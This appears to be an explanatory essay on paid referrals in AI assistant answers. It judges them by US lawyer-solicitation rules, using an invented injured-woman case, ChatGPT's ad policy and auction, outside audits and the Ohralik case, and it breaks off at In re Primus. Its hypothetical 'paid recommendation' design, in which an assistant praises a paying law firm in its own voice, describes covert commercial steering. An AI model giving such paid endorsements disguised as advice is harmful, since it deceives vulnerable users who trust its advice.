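# Sponsored referrals in AI assistant answers, judged by the rules on lawyer solicitation

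## Paid referrals in assistant answers, and the bar rules used to judge them

A sponsored referral directs a person to a business that pays for the referral. Newspapers, search engines and human go-betweens have long sold such referrals, and companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT now sell them too. People ask these assistants about injuries, debts and legal trouble. Some of these people are vulnerable users, meaning that pain, grief, fear or urgency makes it hard for them to compare providers (the lawyers, clinics, lenders and other businesses that receive referrals). For generations, American lawyers have had rules about who may approach a person in that condition, who may take money for sending a client, and what the client must know. Those rules offer a way to judge whether an assistant's operator wrongs a vulnerable user by steering her toward whoever pays.

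Zoltan (2026) checked the companies' own pages on 6 December 2026 for *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* and found that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's AI answers in Search and Amazon's Alexa services carried ads, while Google's Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity carried none. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ChatGPT's ads run in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers have bought them.

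### Four designs, one hospital bed

An invented case helps distinguish the possibilities. A car hit a woman yesterday. From her hospital bed, she tells an AI assistant that the driver's insurer will pay her $8,000 if she signs a release this week, and she asks whether to take it. Suppose an assistant with no advertisers would reply that a release usually ends the claim for good, that doctors may not yet know how serious her injuries are, and that a lawyer could read the offer before she signs. It would then give her the number of the state bar's referral line. Suppose also that a firm called Marlow Injury Law wants her as a client and will pay to get her.

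A separate ad appears below that reply in a box marked "Sponsored", with Marlow's name, a link and a line such as "Hurt in a crash? Free case review." If Marlow stopped paying, the box would go to someone else and the reply would not change.

After its advice about the release, the assistant lists three injury firms near the hospital, with addresses and telephone numbers. Marlow is listed first, and it pays either for that position or to be listed at all. The wording is neutral, and nothing in the list rates Marlow's work above that of the other two.

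In a paid recommendation, the payment changes the assistant's own words. The assistant now replies, "Don't sign yet. Call Marlow Injury Law first. They are excellent with crash victims, and insurers take them seriously." The praise comes in the same voice as the advice not to sign the release yet, so the woman has no obvious reason to trust it less.

In a paid handoff, Marlow pays to receive the woman's details or to take over her chat. In the first version, a button under the reply offers to connect her with a lawyer. When she taps it, Marlow pays $300 for her name, phone number and account of the crash, and has a clerk call the ward ten minutes later. In the second version, the chat continues, but a program run by Marlow writes the replies.

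An operator could label any of these designs "Sponsored", or leave the label off all of them except the separate ad, which has one by definition. Disclosure is therefore a separate question from design, and labelling a recommendation does not stop it from being a recommendation.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static ads from generative ads. A static ad is fixed content that can appear beside an answer without affecting it. A generative ad is an answer that the system has produced partly from sponsored material. In their notation, the system takes a query *x*, gathers information *z*, and writes an output *y*. With a generative ad, some of *z* is included because somebody paid for it, and this changes *y*.

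One can in principle measure how much a payment changes an answer. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) define commercial influence as the probability that the system recommends a product with the paid intervention in place minus the probability without it, for the same user in the same situation. If Marlow's name would appear in 5 of 100 unpaid replies to the woman's question and in 60 of 100 paid ones, the influence is 55 percentage points. If an ad is truly separate from the reply, its influence on the reply is zero. Operators promise this when they tell users that ads do not change answers, but outsiders have to take the promise on trust because they cannot run the unpaid version for comparison.

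The same measure also covers a subtler case. Payment could slant a reply that names no firm, by making it dwell on insurers' tricks and leave out that people with minor injuries sometimes settle sensibly on their own. Every injury lawyer in town would benefit a little, and the effect on the woman in the bed would be much like that of a paid recommendation. Qiu and Mei call this content framing and think it is harder to police than a product mention, because a reader can search a text for a brand name but can only find a slant by comparing the text with an unpaid one.

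Of the four designs, only the separate ad is in wide public use. Qiu and Mei reviewed the main assistants' official documentation as of May 2026 and found labelled ads set apart from the answer, but no production system with a publicly documented auction for inserting sponsored content into the generated text. The separation is not always complete. In some markets Google shows ads within its AI-written overview as well as above and below it. Microsoft's Copilot introduces ads with a sentence of its own, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", explaining how the ad connects to the conversation.

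The closest existing thing to a handoff is a test that OpenAI announced in September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", a chat program that the advertiser sponsors. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from the user's earlier chats. According to that report, the woman would have to click the ad first, and the agent would not have her story unless she told it again.

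### What the Model Rules ask of a lawyer

Each US state makes its own rules for lawyers and disciplines those who break them. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national professional body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct as a template for states to adopt or alter. The ABA last rewrote the template's advertising rules in August 2018. That October, the chair of an ABA committee sent the new text to Connecticut's chief justice, hoping the state would adopt it (Gleason, 2018). Five rules matter for sponsored referrals.

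Rule 7.1 bars lawyers from deceiving people about themselves or their services, including by an omission that leaves the whole message misleading. A true statement can also break the rule. The ABA's comments give the example of a message likely to make a reasonable person believe that she must do something when she need not. They also include unsupported comparisons with other lawyers that sound specific enough to be based on facts. Marlow's box could break the rule whatever the assistant said, if it read "Call today or lose your claim" and she had two years to sue.

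Under Rule 7.2(b) a lawyer may not give "anything of value to a person for recommending the lawyer's services". There are five exceptions. A lawyer may:

- pay the reasonable cost of advertising;
- pay the usual charges of a legal service plan, or of a lawyer referral service that is either not-for-profit or approved by a regulator;
- buy another lawyer's practice;
- agree with another professional to send each other clients, if the arrangement is not exclusive and the client knows of it;
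- give a token present as thanks, so long as nobody meant or expected it as payment.

Whether the rule applies then depends on what counts as "recommending" a lawyer. Under the ABA's definition, a communication recommends a lawyer if it "endorses or vouches for" the lawyer's professional qualities, such as ability, training or character. A directory that lists lawyers by field of practice, "without more", is not a recommendation.

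The separate ad easily fits the first exception. The paid recommendation appears to be what the rule forbids a lawyer to buy, because "excellent with crash victims" vouches for Marlow's abilities. The definition depends on the content of the communication, so it should not matter that software wrote the sentence. The comments do allow lawyers to pay publicists and broadcast spokespersons, so some paid praise is lawful, presumably because listeners can recognize a radio ad. A sentence in the middle of an assistant's advice gives the reader no such cue. Paid placement is harder to classify because it resembles a directory in which the order of the entries is for sale. A separate literature addresses when a bought listing or a sold inquiry becomes a recommendation.

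Rule 7.3 limits solicitation, which it defines narrowly. A communication is solicitation only if the lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, starts it, directs it to a specific person who the lawyer knows or reasonably should know needs legal help in a particular matter, and offers help with that matter. When money is a significant motive, a lawyer may not solicit by "live person-to-person contact", which covers meetings, telephone calls and other real-time speech or video. The reason is that a person already overwhelmed by events can hardly weigh her choices while a lawyer presses for an answer. The ban does not cover contact with other lawyers, family, close friends, past clients or businesses that routinely buy the service. It also does not cover chat rooms or text messages, on the ground that people can easily disregard them. Even in writing, though, a lawyer may not use coercion, duress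 or harassment, or keep soliciting someone who has asked to be left alone.

The comments also exclude messages to the general public, such as internet banners, and messages that answer a request for information or that a computer generates in response to a search. Marlow's box resembles each of these but doesn't quite match any. Marlow wrote it for everybody, like a banner, but it appears because this woman described the crash. It follows a question, but she asked the assistant, not Marlow, and her question was about an insurer's offer. The classification may not matter much in practice, because the ban covers live contact and the box is written text that she can ignore. The clerk's call to the ward is different because Marlow places it, knows about the accident and speaks to her in real time. The call violates Rule 7.3 unless her tap on the button counts as asking for it. A voice assistant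 that urged her aloud to hire Marlow would put similar pressure on her, but the 2018 text requires contact between persons and has no provision for software that talks.

Under Rule 5.4, "A lawyer or law firm shall not share legal fees with a nonlawyer" (*American Bar Association Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2010, as copied by Criminal Defense Wiki). The exceptions mostly cover a firm's internal affairs, such as payments to a dead partner's estate or a profit-sharing pension for office staff. The rule is meant to protect the lawyer's independence of judgment, according to the official comment as Justia reproduces it from one state's code. Injury lawyers commonly charge a share of what the client recovers. If the woman settled for $60,000 and Marlow took a third, its fee would be $20,000. If Marlow then passed a tenth of that fee, $2,000, to the assistant's operator, it would break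 Rule 5.4. A flat $300 for the introduction would not be a share of the fee, though Rule 7.2(b) might still prohibit it.

Lawyers disagree about this rule more than about the others. California's version is stricter than the ABA's model rule, barring fee sharing "directly or indirectly" and naming unlicensed organizations as well as individuals, according to Advocate's *Navigating California Rule 5.4*. By contrast, the board of the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers (2024), whose members specialise in legal ethics, voted unanimously to ask the ABA to revise Rule 5.4, arguing that nonlawyers will inevitably continue to help deliver legal services.

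Under Rule 8.4(a), a lawyer commits misconduct by knowingly helping or inducing someone else to break the rules, or by breaking them "through the acts of another". The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 501* (2022), an advisory reading of the rules on solicitation, gives examples. In one, a lawyer pays a monthly fee to a lead generator, a business that collects inquiries from possible clients and sells them to lawyers. Its staff lurk in chat rooms for survivors of air crashes and faulty medical devices, find out who the members are, and telephone them. The lawyer at first says he neither knows nor cares how the clients arrive. When he later hears about the calls, he asks nothing further and keeps signing people up, so he is responsible for the calls. In another example, a law firm's paralegal works weekends as a paramedic and hands the firm's cards to injured people in the ambulance.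 The supervising lawyer also breaks the rule by promising the paralegal a bonus after learning of this.

Both results depend on what the lawyer knows. The ABA's committee would discipline a lawyer for another's conduct only if the lawyer knew of it and in some way requested or authorized it, though it treats deliberately not asking as a kind of knowledge. Marlow would therefore be open to discipline if it learned from new clients that the assistant was praising it in return for payment, and kept paying.

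### Whom the rules bind

All five rules apply only to lawyers. A state can suspend or disbar Marlow's partners, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have no law licence to lose, and selling a recommendation to a law firm does not make an operator subject to professional discipline. Statutes can also cover people who are not lawyers. Formal Opinion 501 cites a Florida law that forbids people attached to hospitals, police departments, towing services and similar organisations from soliciting on lawyers' behalf. Whether such a law covers a software company depends on its wording.

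The Model Rules bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, though nearly every state gives them some weight, as Ratnaswamy notes in *New ABA Ethics Opinion on Solicitation*. The differences between states can matter a good deal for a chat window. Minnesota has adopted the 2018 definition of solicitation almost word for word (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients*). Ohio still restricts real-time electronic contact. Its rule, as published by the Ohio State Bar Association, also requires a lawyer who writes to someone believed to need help in a particular matter to disclose how the firm learned of that person and the need. Below the woman's chat, an honest disclosure would read something like, "You are seeing this because you told the assistant about your accident."

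For the lawyer who pays, the bar rules are law, in whatever form the lawyer's state has adopted, and they determine which of the four designs a firm may buy. For the company that takes the payment, they can serve only as a moral standard, though one that courts and ethics committees have tested on many real cases. Each rule used this way needs its own argument, because the reasons behind it may not apply to the company. Some do apply, since the woman is in the same pain and hurry, and just as unaware of who paid, whoever steers her. The worry in Rule 5.4 about a lawyer's independent judgment carries over less directly, because an assistant's operator does not conduct her case, though it can sell its own judgment about where she should turn.

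The gap between the two uses is clearest when the lawyer is innocent. Suppose Marlow buys only ordinary separate ads, and the operator, without telling Marlow, tunes the assistant to praise the operator's regular advertisers. Marlow has not violated Rule 8.4(a), because it neither knew of the tuning nor authorized it. The bar rules do not bind the operator, which is not a lawyer. The woman still gets a paid endorsement presented as advice, but no one has broken a bar rule. Anyone who objects to the operator's conduct has to argue from the reasons behind the rules or find a different law.

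## ChatGPT's advertisements for lawyers

Bar rules do not bind companies that sell ad space under an AI assistant's answers, so those companies mostly set the terms on which law firms can advertise there. OpenAI's published terms for ChatGPT have allowed American injury lawyers to advertise since August 2026. OpenAI also promises to keep ads away from people in serious trouble. These two policies are hard to reconcile because injury lawyers' potential clients are mostly people who have been injured.

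### How an ad gets under an answer

OpenAI announced its plan for ads on 16 January 2026, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026), and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Adults on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan see ads, while the more expensive plans have none. People on the free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The woman in the hospital bed would therefore see ads only if she used the free or Go plan and had not turned them off.

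According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, an ad sits below the reply and consists of the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also testing ads in the processing time between prompts. If that format spreads, the woman could see Marlow's name before she sees the advice about the release.

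Marlow writes context hints, which describe the conversations where its services would be relevant, for instance "people asking whether to accept an insurer's offer after a crash". It cannot reserve a search term such as "car accident lawyer". OpenAI's system compares the hints, the ad's text and the linked page with the subject and purpose of the chat. If the user has personalization switched on, the system also draws on her wider use of ChatGPT. A custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

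OpenAI calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance score, and the ad with the highest weighted bid wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the runner-up's weighted bid divided by the winner's relevance score. OpenAI's exact formula may differ.

Suppose Marlow bids $5 a click and scores 0.8 for relevance, which gives 4.0. A rival firm bids $4 and scores 0.9, which gives 3.6. A car rental company bids $6 but scores only 0.3, which gives 1.8. Marlow wins and pays 3.6 ÷ 0.8, or $4.50, if the woman clicks. If its relevance score had been 0.7, it would have lost to the rival despite bidding more. Neither the bid nor the relevance score measures how well a firm handles injury cases.

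Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. As with ordinary advertising, Marlow would owe the money whether or not anyone hired it. An advertiser billed by the click can also have the system look for users who are likely to take a later step, such as filling in a form, and still pay only for clicks. But a system tuned toward completed forms could end up showing the ad more often to people who fill them in without comparing firms, even if nobody at Marlow or OpenAI wanted that.

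OpenAI tells users that advertisers never see their chats and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. So when Marlow's ad appears under the woman's chat, Marlow does not know that she exists. It is hard to call the ad solicitation when OpenAI has the details of her case and the lawyer does not.

An advertiser learns somewhat more when a person clicks its ad. Advertisers can add tracking tags to their links and run separate ads for separate needs. OpenAI's *LegalNature turns conversational intent into completed legal documents*, a customer story written to attract advertisers, describes an online seller of legal forms that did best with one campaign per document. Anyone who clicks its ad for a power of attorney reveals roughly what she was asking ChatGPT about. If Marlow ran one ad about insurers' releases and another about hit-and-run drivers, it could tell which problem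 had brought a visitor to its site without reading her chat.

According to LegalNature's own count, about 40% of visitors from ChatGPT ads between 1 July and 23 August 2026 started a document on arrival, and about 8% finished one. Of the finished documents, 95% took less than an hour. OpenAI gives neither the number of visitors nor a comparison with visitors from search engines, so it is unclear from these figures whether ChatGPT's users are unusually ready to act. An hour may be plenty for a standard form, but it is very little time to choose a lawyer after a serious injury. In this story, OpenAI promotes ads as a way to reach people before they have decided how to handle a legal task.

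### From a blocked topic to a permitted ad

When the test began in February, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics", and gave health, mental health and politics as examples. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), first published in March, has a changelog that records how this position moved:

- In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice. Sensitive conversations stayed off limits.
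- In July it set out which health and financial services could advertise, and where.
- In August it added that legal services may advertise in the United States.
- In September it reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its advertising principles, its business interests or its competitive position.
- In November it gave more detail on where ads may appear and what advertisers must do, and described this as a clarification of existing rules.

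From April, ChatGPT could show an ad to someone asking about a lease, though not necessarily one for legal help. The August change let lawyers buy the same ad space. LegalNature was already advertising in July, apparently before the written policy allowed it.

The changes also made it harder for OpenAI's software to determine which chats should be free of ads. In February the subject of a chat could be enough to keep ads out, and software can recognize a legal question fairly easily. The software now has to assess how badly off the person asking is.

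Under OpenAI's ad policy, licensed professionals in the US may advertise legal advice and representation, for example on personal injury, immigration, legal claims and document preparation. OpenAI "may require" proof that the advertiser is licensed or in good standing. The policy also limits legal ads to those OpenAI has approved in advance. Together, these passages suggest that a firm needs both a licence and OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI does not commit to checking the licence every time.

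OpenAI treats some other businesses that sell to people in difficulty more strictly than lawyers. It bans ads for debt settlement, debt assistance and credit repair, and for health products that exploit distress. A bankruptcy lawyer can apparently advertise to a person who is behind on her credit cards, as long as the conversation does not show serious hardship, but a debt settlement company cannot. OpenAI's policy includes no reason for the difference, but one possible reason is that lawyers are accountable to a state bar.

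Another clause covers lead generators and other go-betweens. Before it collects personal details, an advertiser that passes users to another business must say so "clearly and prominently" and say that the other business will provide the service. If a company called CrashHelp bought the ad instead of Marlow, then before asking for the woman's telephone number it would have to tell her on its page that it is not a law firm and that someone else will represent her. The clause does not require CrashHelp to say that it sells the number, for how much, or how it picks the buyer. It is also unclear whether CrashHelp could advertise legal services at all, because the clause on lawyers refers to licensed professionals and CrashHelp has no licence.

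OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), its contract with advertisers, makes Marlow "solely responsible" for its campaign, including legal compliance, required disclosures and any text that OpenAI's tools generate for it. If such a tool wrote "Call today or lose your claim" and Marlow let it run, Marlow could not blame OpenAI under the contract. OpenAI also keeps the right to change an ad's format, placement and labelling. A firm whose state bar requires a particular disclosure therefore has to fit it into an ad whose appearance OpenAI controls.

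### The hospital bed under the current policy

Marlow easily passes the first tests because it is a licensed American firm in a named category, and its ad, "Hurt in a crash? Free case review", is not misleading if the review is free. The remaining question is whether the ad may appear under this woman's conversation.

OpenAI excludes from advertising conversations that show a real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability. Its examples include grief, coercion, housing instability and "a serious health condition, urgent legal jeopardy, or serious financial hardship". A separate entry excludes sensitive health conditions of the user, a relative or a close friend. The system is supposed to take into account the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Small changes in what the woman types seem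 to affect the result.

| What she writes | What the policy turns on | Ad for Marlow? |
|---|---|---|
| "Does signing a release end an injury claim?" | A legal question with nothing personal in it | Allowed |
| "The other driver's insurer offered me $8,000. Is that low?" | Personal, but she mentions no injury or hardship | Probably allowed |
| "A car hit me yesterday and my neck hurts. Should I take the $8,000?" | Whether a sore neck is a serious or sensitive health condition | Depends on the classifier |
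| "I'm in hospital with a broken pelvis and they want my signature by Friday." | A serious health condition, and perhaps urgent legal jeopardy | Should be blocked |
| A week later, in a new chat: "Best injury lawyers near me" | Nothing sensitive in this conversation | Allowed |

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here roughly "ads allowed" and "no ads". For the sore neck, it has to predict a diagnosis that the woman may not have yet. Neck pain the day after a crash can be trivial or the first sign of a lasting injury, and this uncertainty is also the best reason for her not to sign.

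"Urgent legal jeopardy" is no easier to apply. In ordinary speech, a person in legal jeopardy faces something like arrest, eviction or deportation. The woman has a claim against someone else and could lose it by signing too soon. That is an urgent legal danger, but a program trained on examples of defendants and tenants might not classify it as one. In the fourth message, the broken pelvis should be enough to decide the classification anyway. For someone with a sore neck and the same Friday deadline, the result would depend much more on how the classifier applies the phrase.

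The length of the chat can also matter, because under the policy a passing reference to something sensitive does not necessarily keep ads out. If the woman mentions the hospital once and then asks ten questions about the wording of the release, the system has to classify her condition as still central to the chat or not, whereas a human reader would probably remember that she was in the hospital.

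The last row shows a different gap. OpenAI's exclusion covers only the conversation in which the ad would appear, but the choice of ad can draw on past chats when personalization is on. So what the woman wrote from her hospital bed might help select an injury firm's ad a week later, in a chat that wouldn't trigger the exclusion by itself. OpenAI may filter out such signals, since it says on its help page only that it uses "select signals" from a user's wider history and does not list them. Some states make lawyers wait a fixed period before writing to accident victims. OpenAI's exclusion has no such period and can end as soon as the woman opens a new chat.

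*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the general objection by asking how a language model could reliably recognize a sensitive topic among billions of highly personal questions. The injury cases suggest that even a very good model would still have some of this difficulty. A careful human reviewer could also hesitate over the sore neck, because "serious" has no fixed boundary and the message leaves out facts needed to decide.

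The difficulty is worse for injury advertising than for most goods, because the details that should produce the highest relevance score, such as a recent crash, an injury and an insurer's offer, are also signs of vulnerability. Under a broad reading of "serious health condition", Marlow's ad would reach mainly people with abstract questions or old injuries. Under a narrow reading, it would also appear to people in hospital. OpenAI earns more from the narrow reading, at least at first, but one widely shared screenshot of a law firm's ad beneath a hospital patient's plea for help could cost it far more than the clicks brought in.

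OpenAI's exclusion is stricter than the Model Rules, which allow a lawyer to write to an injured stranger, but its enforcement is weaker than a state bar's. If OpenAI's system shows an ad where the policy forbids it, a user can report the ad, and OpenAI says it will investigate and may pause it. Under the advertising terms, OpenAI may give a credit to an advertiser that complains of a bad placement, if it thinks one is appropriate. OpenAI can also change the policy at any time, and it did so seven times between April and November.

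### Checks from outside

SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking ads and brand mentions in AI systems, ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July 2026. The company benefits if marketers think the subject is important, but it describes its method in some detail. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that 25.94% of the prompts produced an ad, and that there was never more than one, always below the answer.

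SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven (14.35%) was off topic. It converted the prompts, ads and answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close they were. It counted an ad as off topic if it was no closer to its own prompt than ads typically were to prompts picked at random. For example, someone asking about a newspaper subscription would have seen an ad for a Texas electricity company. This rate reflects how well OpenAI matches ads to subjects. The filter for sensitive chats does a separate task and could be more or less accurate.

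The health figures bear more directly on the hospital case. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and only 5% of the healthcare ads were off topic. In February OpenAI had named health first among the topics it would keep free of ads. The prompts were shopping-style queries rather than accounts of illness, so the ads do not show a breach of the current policy, but they do show how much advertising space opened up once the subject alone no longer kept ads out. SE Ranking collected its data before OpenAI's written policy allowed lawyers to advertise, so the study does not measure how often legal questions now bring up ads for law firms.

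It also offers a partial check on OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. The answer above an ad named the advertiser in 4.44% of cases and cited the advertiser's website in 3.63%. Advertising could therefore have raised the average chance of a mention in these answers by at most 4.44 percentage points, and it may have had no effect, since ChatGPT would sometimes name a well-known company anyway. However, counting names would not detect a bias towards a whole trade.

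*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published on 5 August 2026 by academic researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, examines who gets the ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers and found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers.

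Accounts that stood for poorer users received more ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of receiving an ad were multiplied by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference reduces the odds to about 36% of what they were (0.98 to the power of 50). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question. They also cannot say why income mattered. The advertisers' targeting could explain it, and so could differences in what the simulated people talked about.

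People who pay for the more expensive plans see no ads, and among the simulated accounts, the poorer ones saw more ads. If the woman in the hospital has little money, she is probably more likely to see an ad, and she would also find it harder to refuse $8,000 this week.

The tone of the answer matters as well as the ad beneath it. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 shopping questions that real people had typed to chatbots. They put each question three times to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, through both the public websites and the developer versions, and to Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview above the results. They collected 1,536 responses but studied tone only in the 836 from the public pages, of which 700 recommended a product or brand.

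In the answers that made a recommendation, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, with phrases such as "my pick". Gemini did so 7% of the time and AI Overviews 2%. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

The audit did not test whether anyone had paid for these preferences. It covered physical products, and the researchers collected the answers in the Netherlands without logging in, so ChatGPT may be more reserved about lawyers, or with American users. Even so, the result shows that a paid recommendation would differ little from an ordinary ChatGPT answer. ChatGPT already gives personal picks about telephones, so "Call Marlow Injury Law first" would not stand out as it would in a system that rarely expresses a preference.

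ChatGPT's picks also varied when the researchers repeated a question. On average, only 17.8% of the products named across two answers appeared in both. The real overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. An outsider who suspected OpenAI of selling its recommendations would have to compare many answers, because one odd answer would reveal little.

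### Who pays for a free assistant

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they widen access. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and ads help pay for the free and cheap plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports more than 1 billion weekly users and advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about a dollar a year per weekly user, counting those who see no ads. If the money keeps a capable assistant free, the injured woman benefits, because she might otherwise sign the release with no advice.

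*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a monopoly that sells AI plans, supports part of this. In the model, ads can bring useful service to more people but leave others worse off, including subscribers who see no ads. When the company offers both ad-free plans and plans with some ads, the middle plans are lower quality than they would be under subscriptions alone, because ads reduce what people will pay for quality. ChatGPT has competitors, so the result may not apply exactly, but it is a reason to ask whom free access leaves worse off.

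Critics object that advertising divides the operator's loyalties. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, an article on the website of the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, dfewer argues that ads bring in a second customer with more money than the user, and that the developer will start to shape its users to suit its advertisers. US senator Ed Markey warned in a letter to OpenAI that ads could exploit a user's emotional connection with the chatbot. Deda recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Harvard audience in 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort.

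OpenAI replies that it separates ads from answers, and it cites its users' behaviour. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that few users dismissed them. These figures are the company's own averages over all kinds of chat, so they could stay steady even if ads in a small number of legal or medical conversations did real harm. A user who trusts a misplaced ad would not worsen them.

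Anthropic has refused to put ads in Claude. According to Qiu and Mei's summary of its commitment, Claude will not show sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers will not influence its answers, and it will not insert products that nobody asked about. Without ads, Anthropic does not need a classifier to decide whether a sore neck is serious. But other income has to fund free use of Claude, and people who cannot pay get as much of it as Anthropic decides to fund.

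The access argument is a good one for advertising in general but a weak one for injury lawyers' ads. OpenAI announced its $1 billion rate on 31 August, the same month it added legal services to its policy, so lawyers can have contributed very little to it. OpenAI could drop their ads, or show them only to users who ask for a lawyer, and still have nearly all the income it had then to pay for free access.

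## In-person solicitation: Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association

Whether a law firm's ad may appear in ChatGPT depends largely on the user's condition, while bar rules depend more on how the lawyer reaches the person. In most states a lawyer may write to a patient in hospital but may not visit her there to ask for her case. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the main reasons for treating the visit differently in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), which also involved a car crash victim in hospital.

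### What Ohralik did

On 13 February 1974, a lawyer named Ohralik was collecting his mail in Montville, Ohio, when the postmaster's brother told him about a crash eleven days earlier. An uninsured driver had hit a car driven by Carol McClintock, whom Ohralik knew slightly. Carol and her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, both 18, had gone to hospital. Ohralik telephoned Carol's parents, went to their house and suggested that they hire a lawyer. Carol's mother said that the decision was up to Carol.

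Ohralik found Carol in traction. After briefly discussing her condition, he said he would represent her and asked her to sign an agreement, but she wanted to speak to her parents first. On his way back to her parents, he photographed the scene of the accident and picked up a tape recorder, which he hid under his raincoat. He read the family's insurance policy and found that it would pay up to $12,500 to each of the young women, because the other driver had no insurance. By then Carol had phoned her parents to say he could go ahead. Two days later, in her hospital room, she signed a contract giving him a third of whatever she recovered.

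Ohralik went uninvited to Wanda Lou's home on the day she left the hospital, and secretly recorded most of their conversation. He offered her a "little tip" about the insurance clause. She said she didn't really understand what was going on. He said his services would cost her nothing, since he would take a third if she won and no fee if she lost. He told her to agree by saying "O.K.", and she did. The next day her mother told him that they did not want to sue anyone or have him as their lawyer, but he insisted that Wanda Lou had made a binding agreement.

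Both young women dismissed Ohralik, but he demanded money from each of them. The insurer was willing to pay Wanda Lou but would not release her cheque while Ohralik claimed to represent her, and he wanted $2,466.66 to give up the claim. Carol settled with the insurer through another lawyer, whom she paid $900, and received the full $12,500. Ohralik sued her for breach of contract, and she paid him $4,166.66 to end the suit.

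After the two complained, a disciplinary board recommended a public reprimand, but Ohio's supreme court suspended Ohralik indefinitely. He appealed on the ground that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what he had told them about their rights and his services. He had some reason to hope, because a year earlier the U.S. Supreme Court had held that states may not ban truthful advertising of routine legal services.

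### Why Ohio could suspend him

No justice dissented from the decision to uphold the suspension. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion for the Court began with the pressure a lawyer can exert in person. People who read an advertisement are free to act on it or not, but a lawyer in the room often wants an answer at once, and Wanda Lou gave hers during a single visit.

A person who has to answer at once also can't compare lawyers or hear another view from anyone close to her before she agrees. Powell contrasted this with someone who seeks out a lawyer for the first time. That person may know just as little law, but she has chosen the lawyer and the time, and has had the chance to talk to family, friends or a referral agency first.

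Powell also thought the lawyer and the prospective client were badly matched, because the lawyer is trained in persuasion and the client may be "unsophisticated, injured, or distressed". She may trust the lawyer even if he is not competent or she doesn't need one. Her trouble makes her easier to influence and an uninvited visit more intrusive.

The last reason was the difficulty of getting reliable evidence, since often the only witnesses are the lawyer and the person he approached, who may be too upset to remember the details. Even Ohralik's tape did not settle what he had said. Wanda Lou testified that it left out his opening remarks, in which he had said he was a lawyer and offered to represent her. He disputed this but admitted that he had not started the recorder until he was sitting in her living room.

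Ohralik argued that Ohio had to prove he had overreached or done some specific harm. The Court disagreed, because the rule was meant to prevent harm in circumstances likely to produce it. Similarly, a driver over the limit breaks a drink-driving law even if he gets home safely. If the bar had to prove undue pressure each time, the lack of other witnesses would also make its case depend on the memory of a person who was in pain when it happened.

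Ohio's rules allowed Ohralik to tell both women about the insurance clause and urge them to see a lawyer, but barred him from then taking the work that came from that advice.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that Ohio could discipline Ohralik but worried about broader bans. He pointed out that Ohralik's information was apparently correct, and that many people never claim what they are owed because they don't know they have a legal problem or can't find a lawyer. He doubted that a state could forbid "benign" solicitation, meaning truthful, unpressured advice to a person physically and emotionally able to decide, which neither of Ohralik's clients clearly was.

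### Three cases that came out differently

On the same day, in *In re Primus*, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the public reprimand of Edna Smith Primus, a South Carolina lawyer. She had met a group of women whom doctors had sterilized as a condition of public medical assistance. She later wrote to one of them, Mary Etta Williams, that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) would represent her without charge.

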